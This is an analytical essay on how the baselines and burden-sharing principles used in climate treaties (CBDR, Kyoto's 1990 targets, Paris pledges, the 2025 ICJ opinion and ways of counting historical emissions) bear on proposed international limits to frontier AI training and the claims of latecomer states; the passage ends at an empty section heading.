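# Climate burden-sharing and the right to develop frontier AI

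## What is a baseline, and why does the choice matter?

A baseline is the situation people compare an agreement with to judge who gains from it, who loses, and by how much. Governments have argued over baselines in climate talks since they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The same argument now arises over proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few states already have companies that build such models, but most do not. A state without such a company may count as gaining or losing from the same agreement, depending on the baseline.

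In this example, the numbers are invented, and a single score covers everything a state cares about here: its safety, its income and its standing among other states. A state with no frontier developer would score 30 in an unregulated race, because it has no lead and may well be harmed if someone else's system does serious damage. Under a regime that lets only the states already at the frontier build frontier AI, it would score 40, because the race slows and the danger falls. Under equal rules, with the same limits and permissions for everyone, it would score 60.

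The exclusive regime gives the excluded state 40, which is a third more than the 30 it would get in the race and a third less than the 60 it would get under equal rules. Whether the regime is good for that state therefore depends on the baseline. A diplomat from a leading state and one from the excluded state can accept all three numbers and still disagree, without either being mistaken, because they disagree about whether to compare 40 with 30 or with 60.

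### Forecasts, past levels and entitlements

Some baselines, such as the 30, are forecasts of what would happen without the agreement. Even with perfect foresight, "without the agreement" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody signs and the race goes on, or that the others sign and one state stays out. The second is the comparison that matters to a government deciding whether to join. The two baselines can have very different values. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States and China halted development but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up with them, probably in a couple of years. For a state that might be that actor, staying out could look much better than 30.

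The stronger party also has some control over what a forecast baseline will be. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. Suppose he carries this out, and our excluded state had been counting on hosting some. Its score in the unregulated race drops, say from 30 to 20. The exclusive regime, still worth 40, now counts as a gain of 20 instead of 10, only because one of its likely sponsors made the alternative worse.

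A past level is a different sort of baseline. Climate targets often take a country's emissions in 1990 and ask for a cut of so many per cent. Records settle a past level more easily than any forecast, although somebody still has to pick the year. The nearest AI equivalent would use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Imagine a rule that holds every state to the largest training run it had completed by some date. A state whose companies had reached 10^26 FLOP keeps that much. One whose companies had reached 10^23 may use a thousandth of it, and a state that had trained nothing gets nothing. (Shares in proportion to past use go by the name of grandfathering, and they have defenders as well as critics.)

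An entitlement is what a party is due, regardless of what would happen otherwise or what happened before. The 60 in the example is an entitlement baseline only if someone holds that the excluded state is owed equal rules. Otherwise it is just the score under another possible regime. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) supports this kind of claim by arguing that the right to development and cultural rights require equal opportunities for individuals and nations to take part in developing and using AI. It also grants that these rights are conditional and that AI's harmful effects must be weighed. Some governments make similar claims.

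Suppose the same numbers describe a worker's daily pay. Her contract promises 60, but her employer has been paying her 30 and would have continued to do so. He now offers 40. She gains 10 relative to both her past pay and the forecast, but she is still 20 short of what the contract promises. Few people would tell her she has nothing to complain about, because the contract settles what she is due. No such contract exists in the AI case, so the argument has to be about whether the state was ever owed the 60.

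Only the entitlement is a moral claim from the outset. "You will be 10 better off than without the treaty" is a prediction, and "Emissions are lower than in 1990" is a measurement. Adding "so you have been treated fairly" turns either into a moral claim, which needs a further premise. For the forecast, the premise is that it is fair to hold the party to whatever it would have had without the treaty. For the past level, it is that each party was entitled to what it held on the chosen date. Both premises may be defensible, but each needs a defense, and a negotiator who presents the forecast as the neutral starting point has not given one.

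### Why a limit on training falls unevenly

The size of the gap between the scores depends in practice on what an agreement restricts. Most proposals restrict training, because software is easy to copy and hard to police once it exists. But making a frontier model takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, so inspectors can watch a training run roughly as they watch the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

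Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and takes its numerical threshold from a 2025 Californian statute that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. On published estimates as of 30 July 2026, France and Canada had no frontier developer by the Californian threshold. Their best-known AI companies, Mistral AI and Cohere, train and release general-purpose models that fall below it.

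An early state is one whose developers already train frontier AI, which at present means the United States and China. A latecomer state has no frontier developer, and a restriction would stop it from gaining one. France, for example, has no frontier developer by the test above, but it is a latecomer only relative to a rule that would keep it from getting one. A latecomer does not have to be a poor country or one that has done little with AI.

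The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how a ceiling affects the two groups. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but people could keep using existing AI. The same ceiling would apply to every member, but early states would join with models that latecomers could not lawfully match in scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be a hundred times the ceiling. The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and its export controls on chips would mainly affect states outside it.

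The early states also give up every larger model they had planned, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. A latecomer that joined might get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses, and its citizens could still use existing models, whoever trained them. But it would lose the chance to build at the frontier, and the control and bargaining power that come with having built something. How much that chance is worth depends on whether the state would ever have taken it, which again has to be forecast.

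Some designs protect the lead more openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the NATO states and China agreeing to cap training compute when the United States is about seven months ahead of China. He recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that they have time to stay ahead if a non-signatory that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building. He chooses four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took around that long to build. This is prudent for the signatories, but it treats the newcomer's catching up as an emergency. Finke does expect the signatories to press other states to join, and he thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would eventually do so.

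No government has adopted any of these schemes. So far they have only talked, in some cases between just two states. WGCU quotes Trump as saying, after his November meeting with Xi Jinping, that they would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but with no details. Days before the meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings in the field. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement and hopes that the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

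### Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit

Would a regime run by the early states have any right to bind the rest? *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out a general standard for questions of this kind, developed with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Kyoto Protocol's climate regime in mind. It calls an institution legitimate when it has the right to rule. This means that its agents are morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and that those under the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they approve of each rule. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this bar lower than justice, because people disagree too much about justice to coordinate on it and because progress towards it needs working institutions in the meantime.

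"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes three standards for judging an institution's legitimacy. The institution should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, it should not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals, and it should deliver "comparative benefit". The third standard uses two baselines. The first is having no such institution, because the institution has to provide benefits that states and people cannot get otherwise. The second is the best alternative within reach, because an institution's legitimacy also comes into question if another feasible institution would provide significantly greater benefits, provided that the transition would not be too burdensome and the alternative respects the same basic rights.

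The exclusive AI regime passes the first comparison for the latecomer, at 40 against 30. The second is harder, because the latecomer's 60 under equal rules counts against the regime only if equal rules are feasible. They might not be, since early states might refuse to sign or inspectors might be unable to watch so many more sites. The condition as Buchanan and Keohane state it leaves open whether a refusal by the powerful makes an alternative infeasible or merely unwelcome to them, and the answer could decide whether the regime passes. The result also depends on whose benefits count, since the 60 is only one state's score. If equal rules put more developers close to a dangerous capability, everyone else's score could fall, and the alternative might not be better overall.

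Buchanan and Keohane do not treat their conditions for legitimacy as strictly necessary. An institution that fails one or two may still be legitimate if no acceptable alternative is available, life without it would be grim, and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. This matters for AI because the people proposing limits often believe that the alternative is very grim. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The worse the forecast, the more inequality a regime can contain and still be legitimate. Latecomers therefore have an interest in who makes the forecast, and private firms in the early states hold much of the evidence about what frontier models can do. Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial remedy by presuming that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it.

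A latecomer's signature would not settle the question either. They observe that joining the WTO is hardly voluntary for a weak democratic state, since staying out costs so much. But they also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto.

Neither of their comparisons uses an entitlement as its baseline. They acknowledge the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and take unjustifiably more of the benefits even where everyone gains, and they concede that a bare human-rights minimum does not answer it. They respond by requiring an institution to allow informed argument about its own terms. That seems a sensible requirement for an AI regime, but it does not settle the latecomer's claim to the 60, because a regime could be legitimate by their standard and still give a latecomer less than it is due.

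### Why look at climate

Climate is the field where states have had this kind of dispute the longest. The countries that industrialised first had burned coal and oil for generations, and grown rich, before anyone asked other countries to limit their use of the same fuels to reduce a shared danger. Climate treaties address this through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state must act but not equally.

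Writers on AI agreements already draw on this record to some extent. Finke's survey of how states leave treaties includes the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr name climate policy as one precedent for collective action on frontier AI.

In the debate over fossil fuels, poorer countries argued that limiting a dangerous technology could also limit their development, because coal and oil, unlike nuclear weapons, were a way out of poverty. That makes fossil fuels a useful comparison for frontier AI, although nuclear weapons are the more usual one and may be better for questions of inspection. The two differ in that much of the carbon dioxide from an early factory is still in the air and warming it, whereas a finished AI training run leaves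 behind a model, which may do harm, do good, or go out of use.

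## How did the climate treaties divide duties between states?

In 1992 governments negotiated the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles, alongside the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty. Both contain the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), but the two versions differ by a few words, and states have argued about those words ever since.

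Principle 7 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives two reasons for asking more of developed countries. States have made "different contributions to global environmental degradation", with developed countries doing more of the damage, and developed countries also have more technology and money to address it.

Each reason supports its own reading of CBDR. On the blame reading, a state's duty grows with its historical responsibility, meaning its past contribution to the problem, while on the capability reading it grows with what the state can do now. In 1992 both readings gave the heaviest duties to much the same countries. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, cites figures from the UN's climate science panel showing that developed countries emitted 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed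 countries 0.4%. By her figures, income is also very unequal, with national income per head in Iceland about a hundred times that in South Sudan.

The blame and capability readings assign different duties when a poor country grows rich. It can now pay, but other countries emitted most of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so its duty stays light under the blame reading and becomes heavier under the capability reading. An old industrial country whose economy collapses keeps a heavy duty under the first reading but has a lighter one under the second. The readings also start from different baselines. Blaming a state for its past emissions requires comparing what it emitted with what it should have emitted. The capability reading considers only a state's current wealth, however that wealth was acquired.

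Developing countries had wanted Principle 7 to put more weight on the past. In March 1992 China and Pakistan submitted a draft for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries (United Nations, *Principles on General Rights and Obligations*, 1992). It would have required developed countries to supply money and clean technology because of their "main historical and current responsibility" for environmental damage. The final version drops "historical". In it, developed countries acknowledge the pressures their societies "place" on the environment, in the present tense, and accept a responsibility in the "pursuit of sustainable development". States can accept this responsibility for a task without admitting fault.

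The United States objected even to this. According to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, no other country would support reopening the text, so the US delegation filed a written statement of its reservations. The delegation rejected any interpretation of Principle 7 that implied American obligations or liabilities, or any reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries. It also opposed the right to development in Principle 3. The United States has continued to object to CBDR. According to *Reservation by the United States to guiding principle p)*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, it did so in 2013, in 2016 and at the following assembly, when the agency listed CBDR among the principles for its climate measures.

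### The Framework Convention and its lists

Negotiators took more care over the treaty because it would bind them. Under Article 3(1) of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the parties should protect the climate in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and developed countries should "accordingly" take the lead. The added words favour the capability reading, and the article has no equivalent of Rio's "different contributions". Past emissions appear only in the preamble, where the parties note that the largest share came from developed countries. Rajamani observes that they deliberately did not link this to responsibility. A defender of the blame reading can still ask why the article mentions "responsibilities" if duties were meant to depend only on capabilities.

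The United States also tried to stop Article 3 from becoming law outside the treaty. Rajamani describes American amendments that would have made the principle a guide for the parties and confined it to the Convention. One result of this effort is a footnote stating that article titles are there "solely to assist the reader", so the heading "Principles" has no legal weight of its own.

A state's duties under the Convention depend on which lists it is on. All parties must compile inventories of their emissions and run programmes to limit them. The parties in Annex I, which are the developed countries and the former socialist economies of Europe, must also adopt policies that show they are taking the lead. Annex II leaves out the former socialist economies. Its members must pay for developing countries' reporting and cover the agreed extra costs of those countries' climate measures.

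The Convention introduced 1990 emissions as the baseline for Annex I parties, and this baseline later dominated climate policy. The wording is very indirect. These parties report on their policies "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels, and a separate clause recognises that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. According to the United Nations University's *The climate change convention*, the European Community and Japan supported the 1990 level and the United States opposed it. The parties settled on a voluntary aim.

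Nobody wrote down criteria for the lists. Rajamani notes that Annex I broadly matches the membership of the OECD, a group of industrial economies, at the time, but that countries put themselves on it. Under the Convention, a state's listing can change only with that state's approval. A state outside Annex I may volunteer for Annex I duties, but a country that prospered after 1992 could stay off the list indefinitely. South Korea, for example, has never joined Annex I, although it has been an OECD member since 1996.

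Developing countries got some language about growth. Under Article 3(4) of the UNFCCC, the parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". This is weaker than the "inalienable right of States and people to development" in the Group of 77's draft for Rio. The right in the treaty belongs to every party, including rich countries, covers only the promotion of sustainable development, and doesn't specify how much coal a country may burn.

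Article 4(7) is more useful to a poor state. Under it, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend" on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology, and will take into account that development and ending poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". If the money does not arrive, a poor state has a legal reason for doing less. In the preamble, the parties also forecast that developing countries' share of global emissions "will grow to meet their social and development needs". They plainly accepted that growth but put no figure on it.

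### Kyoto's percentages of 1990

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the voluntary aim was inadequate and opened talks on numerical targets. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I. The parties had therefore settled which countries would have targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol before they agreed on any of the numbers.

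Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) gives each developed country an emissions target as a "percentage of base year or period". The base year was normally 1990, and the targets covered 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% could emit an average of 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million tonnes over the five years. This total was called its "assigned amount".

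The European Union's target was 92% of base-year emissions, the United States' 93% and Japan's 94%. Russia and Ukraine had 100%, so they did not have to cut below the base year. Norway had 101%, Australia 108% and Iceland 110%, so these three could emit more than in the base year. Neither reading of CBDR easily explains these numbers. Norway, Australia and Iceland were all rich, and Australia's emissions per head were among the highest in the world. Governments bargained over the percentages, each citing its own circumstances. Iceland and Norway, for example, already had very clean electricity and few cheap cuts left to make.

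Former socialist economies could also choose a base year other than 1990. The Convention had promised them flexibility on "the historical level" of emissions used as a reference, and Kyoto put this into effect. Poland used 1988 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987, before their heavy industry collapsed. A hypothetical country might have emitted 120 units in 1988, 100 in 1990 and 80 by 1997, with a target of 94% of its base-year emissions. It could emit 94 units a year with 1990 as the base, or about 113 with 1988. Both limits are above its 1997 emissions, but choosing 1988 raises the limit by about 19 units, roughly three times the six units that the target cuts from the 1990 level.

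Kyoto set rich countries' targets relative to their 1990 emissions, so those that emitted more in 1990 could go on emitting more. It therefore grandfathered their emissions, with adjustments. In 1997 Brazil proposed basing targets on each country's contribution to warming instead, but the parties did not adopt the proposal.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries had no targets, and so no base year or assigned amount. This split between developed and developing countries was the clearest application of CBDR in any climate treaty, but it did not last. Rajamani argues that it led to the Protocol's demise, because developed countries found it unpalatable and insisted that the next agreement should not assign different kinds of commitment to different lists of countries.

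### Paris and the self-chosen baseline

CBDR was almost left out of the next round of talks. Developed countries wanted new wording to reflect that some developing countries had become much richer since 1992, and developing countries refused. The decision that launched the talks, in Durban in 2011, did not mention the principle. It returned in Lima in 2014, soon after a joint statement by the United States and China, with the added phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which also appears in Article 2(2) of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Rajamani explains that both sides could accept the phrase because they could interpret it differently. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, since capabilities evolve anyway, while the United States could argue that countries would now move between categories as they grew.

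The Paris Agreement has no annexes. Its articles still refer to developed and developing countries but don't define the terms, and in practice each state decides for itself which it is. Every party must submit a "nationally determined contribution", a climate plan whose content it chooses. Article 4(4) keeps some of the old division. Developed countries should continue to take the lead with absolute, economy-wide emission cuts, while developing countries should increase their efforts and move towards such targets over time. The parties also accepted in Article 4(1) that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries.

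Under Article 4(3) of the Paris Agreement, the nearest thing to a common baseline is each state's own current pledge. A new pledge should go beyond it and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", as well as its differentiated responsibilities. A state that started with a weak pledge can go beyond it fairly easily.

The Agreement lets states measure the cuts in their contributions from any starting point they choose. In the first round, the European Union promised a cut from its 1990 level, and the United States promised one from its level in 2005, when its emissions were near their peak. Indonesia had to make its own forecast of what it would otherwise emit, and promised a cut from that.

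No one has the job of checking whether a contribution is fair. Under rules the parties agreed in 2018, each state must explain why it considers its plan fair and ambitious, but Rajamani finds that states mostly choose indicators that suit them. The parties review their progress every five years, but only collectively, so the review does not show which states have fallen short of their share. Galvao Ferreira points out in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that the treaties have never listed the criteria for a fair share. Negotiators have appealed to past emissions, current emissions, emissions per head, wealth, technology and stage of development, without agreeing how much any of these should count. However, she thinks two expectations have survived since 1992, that developed countries lead and that the division should be equitable.

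### The International Court of Justice in 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but they carry a lot of authority, and Rajamani reports that litigants in national courts are already using this one.

The judges accepted both readings of CBDR. They held that the principle reflects a need to share burdens equitably, taking into account "historical and current contributions" to cumulative emissions as well as present capabilities, national circumstances and development. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, thinks this resolves the old dispute over whether past emissions are relevant at all. She also admits that the treaties gave the Court little basis for this. The words "historical responsibility" occur only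 once in the parties' decisions, in a preamble from Cancún in 2010. The Mexican presidency drafted that text itself and offered it in the last hours as take it or leave it, and the Court did not cite it.

The judges also read the phrase from Lima to mean that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static". They described a spectrum, with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and in between some states that have progressed a great deal since 1992 and can now do more. Judge Xue objected in a separate opinion. By her count, this middle group contains 110 developing states, between 40 developed and 44 least developed ones, and she argued that the treaties provide no legal basis for it and no credible criteria. Rajamani answers, correctly, that the treaties provide no criteria for any other category either. But this leaves the objection about legal basis unanswered,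 because countries put themselves on the annex lists, while some of the states in the Court's middle group never agreed to be in it.

The Court left the legal status of CBDR vague. It called the principle a guide to interpreting other rules and said it "does not establish new obligations". Vice-President Sebutinde thought the principle should have produced additional obligations for developed countries. Xue called it directly applicable law, though Rajamani finds no legal reasoning behind that claim. The Court also did not decide whether a state's vulnerability to climate damage is a separate reason to ask less of that state.

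Lawyers disagree most about the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This duty is part of customary law, so it applies even to states that have not joined a climate treaty. A state complies by acting with due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected of it. The judges made that standard depend on the state's capabilities, and ultimately on "all the means at its disposal". They did not say whether a long record of emissions makes the standard stricter.

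The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the Court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave the practical weight to present capability. This risks presenting existing inequalities as neutral starting points, "effectively shifting the baseline" for judging what states owe. The effects would reach beyond emission cuts to money and technology, which a poor state can claim as owed to it because of past emissions. If past emissions have no practical role, the same claim looks like a request for aid.

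This criticism seems right about customary law but too strong about the Paris Agreement. Matthias Petel's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) quotes a passage in which the Court held that the standard for assessing a state's national contribution under the Agreement varies with, among other things, its historical emissions. But a state that leaves the Agreement, as the United States has, no longer has to submit such a contribution. Customary law still binds it, but the Court did not say whether historical emissions affect a state's duties under that law.

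Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted less emphasis on past emissions than the majority gave them. In a joint declaration, they stressed capabilities and national circumstances and warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". Judge Yusuf, by contrast, accused the Court of drawing a "formalistic veil" over the disparities in how much states have emitted.

Petel criticizes the opinion for containing no quantities. The judges did not discuss how to divide the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit while keeping to the Paris temperature goals. Sharing it equally among all people would give very different results from sharing it partly in proportion to past emissions. The Court left the question to national courts, which he says have often picked the criterion that requires the least of their own government. He allows that the Court's caution may have been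 wise, given the political climate.

Rajamani is more hopeful about the opinion but has a similar worry about its use. Under the Paris Agreement, each state decides for itself whether its past emissions oblige it to do more and whether it belongs in the middle of the spectrum. The opinion gives others better grounds for criticising a state that ignores these questions, but they will mostly have to do so outside the UN climate talks, for instance in court.

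### What a latecomer can claim

The climate treaties give countries that industrialise late lighter duties, or the same duties at a later date. The Convention requires these countries to produce reports and programmes, and recognises that their emissions will grow. The Kyoto Protocol set them no emissions targets, and the Paris Agreement allows their emissions to peak later than those of richer states.

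None of the climate treaties gives a developing country a right to emit any stated quantity. Only developed countries with Kyoto targets have held anything like such a right, because a cap is also an allowance, and they could sell the part they did not use. Developing countries could emit as much as they wanted while those targets applied, but only because no rule limited them, and without caps they had no unused allowances to sell.

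The ICJ has since made the lighter duty more clearly temporary. It held that the standard of diligence rises as a state develops and its capacity increases, but it did not name an income or emissions level at which the standard changes. A latecomer can use the law to argue for more time and outside help, but it would have much more trouble finding a rule that entitles it to emit as much per person as the early industrial countries did while becoming rich.

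## How are past emissions counted against a country?

Kyoto's targets depended on what each country had emitted in 1990 and on how well it bargained. A few months before they were agreed, Brazil proposed that developed countries together cut their emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020 (UNFCCC, 1997). Each country's share of the cut would be proportional to how much its emissions had warmed the planet.

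Brazil opposed a "flat rate", the same percentage cut from 1990 levels for every developed country. A flat rate is hard on countries that kept their emissions low before 1990, because they have already made the cheap cuts. It also leaves out emissions from earlier decades. Under Brazil's plan, a developed country that exceeded its limit would also pay into a fund for developing countries, at a rate Brazil equated to $10 per tonne of carbon. Developing countries could draw on the fund in proportion to their own contributions to warming, because Brazil reasoned that cuts mattered most in the largest emitters among them.

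China endorsed the proposal when Brazil raised it again at a meeting in Bonn. According to India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal*, the EU, the United States, Switzerland and Australia doubted the data and the method for reconstructing old emissions. In *Responsibility and Climate Change*, a presentation for Brazil's science ministry, Miguez (2006) complained that the Kyoto negotiators had never tried to find an objective criterion.

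### From tonnes to degrees

Brazil's method calculated a country's share of warming from its emissions in three steps. First, emissions raise the concentration of a gas in the air, and that added concentration then decays. By Brazil's figures, 80% of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be there in 2020, but only 8% of the methane. Second, the gas traps heat at a rate proportional to its concentration. Third, the heat builds up, so the rise in temperature is roughly proportional to the sum of the concentration over the years.

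The last step mistakenly makes an old tonne count for more than a new one, on the reasoning that it has had longer to add heat. edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries’ contribution to CO2 increases* reports on a study that found the original method scientifically incorrect and biased against developed countries. In most climate models, carbon dioxide produces its warming within a few years.

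Climate scientists now use a simpler rule for carbon dioxide, which treats warming as proportional to cumulative emissions. *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide* (Jones, Peters and colleagues, 2023) multiplies cumulative emissions by 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes. Humans emitted 2,471 billion tonnes between 1851 and 2021, which gives 1.11°C of warming. A country's share of this warming is its share of those emissions, regardless of when it emitted them.

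Methane needs separate treatment because it lasts only about nine years in the air, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. A country that reduces its methane emissions can cool the planet slightly. Jones and colleagues use a formula that gives most of the weight to the past twenty years.

### The start year

Brazil's figures, which cover only developed countries, show how much the start year matters. Britain's share of the group's responsibility is 13.5% if the count includes the carbon dioxide already in the air in 1990, and 4.3% if it doesn't. Leaving out that carbon dioxide also lowers the United States' share from 41.9% to 36.9%, while the share of Japan, which industrialised later, rises from 3.8% to 8.1%. For a collective cut of 20% by 2010, Britain would have had to cut its emissions by 63% and Japan by 9%.

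The British figure is probably too high, since the method gave old emissions too much weight. Brazil also had national data only from 1950, so it estimated earlier emissions by assuming that each country's emissions had grown since 1840 at the same rate as from 1950 to 1973. In the data of Jones and colleagues, Britain's share of developed countries' warming from fossil carbon dioxide works out at about 7% by 2021, although part of the difference from Brazil's figure reflects Britain's cuts since 1990.

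A later start year also moves responsibility from developed to developing countries. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, calculate that the Annex I countries' share of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 fell from 61% in 1992 to 52% by the end of 2024. For their share to fall that far, they must have produced well under half of global emissions after 1992. China's cumulative emissions were 41% of the EU's in 1992 and have since overtaken them, so a count that began in 1992 would put China far ahead of the EU.

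### Gases, land and trade

The table gives each country's share of the global total under several ways of counting. The first three rows come from Jones and colleagues, and the other two come from *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown* (Hickel, 2020). The two sources use somewhat different data, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

| Emissions counted | United States | EU | China | India |
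|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, including land use, 1851–2021 | 17.3% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 4.8% |
| Carbon dioxide only, including land use, 1851–2021 | 20.9% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| Carbon dioxide only, without land use, 1851–2021 | 24.4% | 16.9% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Carbon dioxide only, without land use, 1850–2015 | 26% | 23% (with UK) | 12% | 3% |
| The same, but by place of consumption from 1970 | 28% | 25% (with UK) | 11% | 3% |

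Land use here mostly means clearing forests, which releases the carbon in trees and soil. It accounts for 30% of the warming from carbon dioxide worldwide, but 85% of Brazil's contribution and 18% of the United States'. Including it reduces the EU's share by about five percentage points. In Germany and France, forests have absorbed more carbon since 1850 than land use has released.

The count begins after Europeans had cleared much of their forest, so it understates Europe's contribution to warming. Jones and colleagues cite work suggesting that including earlier clearing would change a region's share of global warming by only a few per cent. They also warn that land-use emissions are much less certain than fossil emissions. Their data sources differ on whether China's forests have mostly grown or shrunk.

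Counting methane and nitrous oxide more than doubles India's calculated contribution to warming, measured in degrees, and raises China's by 56%. For the United States and the EU, the increase is 30% or less. Much of this gas comes from cattle, rice fields and fertiliser. An Indian negotiator could reasonably argue that a country should not have to answer for a poor farmer's rice field in the same way as a rich commuter's car, even though emissions from both warm the planet.

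These choices can determine which group of countries has contributed more to warming. In 1997 Brazil calculated that developing countries' contribution would not match that of developed countries until 2147. Jones and colleagues find that it was already larger by 2021, at 53.5% against 44.8%, if all three gases and land use are counted. If only fossil carbon dioxide is counted, developed countries' share was still 62%. Rapid growth in developing countries' emissions also helps explain why Brazil's date was so far off. China, for example, has more than tripled its annual carbon dioxide emissions since 2000.

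Adjusting for trade changes countries' shares only slightly, despite the attention it gets. Consumption accounting assigns the emissions from making a product to the country that uses it. In Hickel's figures, this adds two percentage points each to the shares of the United States and the EU and takes one from China's. Evans (2021), in *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?*, uses trade data from 1990 and includes land use in the total. He finds that China's share falls by 1.1 points and the United States' rises by 0.3.

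Nobody has the trade data to count nineteenth-century emissions by consumption. Evans notes that nearly 20% of Britain's energy use in 1890 went into goods for export. A full count by consumption would assign the emissions from those goods to the countries that bought them. Applying the method only to recent decades reduces China's total for its exports but not Britain's for its earlier ones. Consumption is also not obviously the right test of responsibility, since the exporting country profits from the sale too.

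### Colonies and populations

Territorial counts assign emissions from colonial India to modern India. *Revealed* (2023), an analysis by the climate news site Carbon Brief, assigns emissions under colonial rule to the ruling power instead, which nearly doubles Britain's contribution. Jha and Nandi's *Accounting for colonial rule reduces India’s climate role by 15%* reports that India's share falls from 3.4% to 2.9% and that Britain rises to fourth place in the world. The United States is hardly affected, because it became independent before it produced most of its emissions.

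National totals also put populous countries at a disadvantage. Evans and Viisainen divide each country's total since 1850 by its 2024 population, which gives 1,570 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person for the United States, 682 for the EU and 227 for China. An update, *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026), puts the US figure at 25 times India's.

Another method adds up a country's emissions per person for each past year, which gives past and present populations equal weight. This changes the rankings a lot. In Evans's 2021 analysis, New Zealand comes first by this method, with 5,764 tonnes, but thirteenth, with 962 tonnes, when he divides its total emissions by its current population. Settlers cleared much of New Zealand's forest in the nineteenth century, when few people lived there. The annual method divides the resulting emissions among that small population, which produces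 very high figures per person, while the other method divides them among everyone alive today.

The climate scientist Pierre Friedlingstein told Evans that per-person figures should not be read as shares of responsibility, because warming depends on total emissions. Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, prefers no population adjustment to a "dodgy" one. They are right that per-person figures do not measure how much warming a country caused, but these figures are still useful for judging whether a country used more than its share.

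### China overtakes the EU

According to Evans and Viisainen, China's cumulative emissions reached 312 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, passing the EU's 303 billion. In an update, Evans put China's total at 336 billion tonnes by the end of 2025, or 13% of the world's. The EU had 12%, and the United States had 542 billion tonnes, over a fifth of the total.

China's lead over the EU depends on the choices above. These figures include land use but count only carbon dioxide. In 2021, China was still behind the EU on fossil carbon dioxide alone but already ahead on all three gases. The EU figure also excludes Britain, which has left the bloc, and adding back its share of about 3% would put the EU ahead again. Evans and Viisainen doubt that China will ever pass the United States, given current policies and technology trends in both countries.

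Negotiators have started to bring cumulative emissions into arguments over money. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, one option in a draft text would have made developed countries divide their payments according to cumulative emissions. Another would have required payments from any of the ten largest cumulative emitters with income per head above a certain level. Evans and Viisainen point out that the second option would have included China, which insists it will pay only voluntarily.

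### Emissions beyond a fair share

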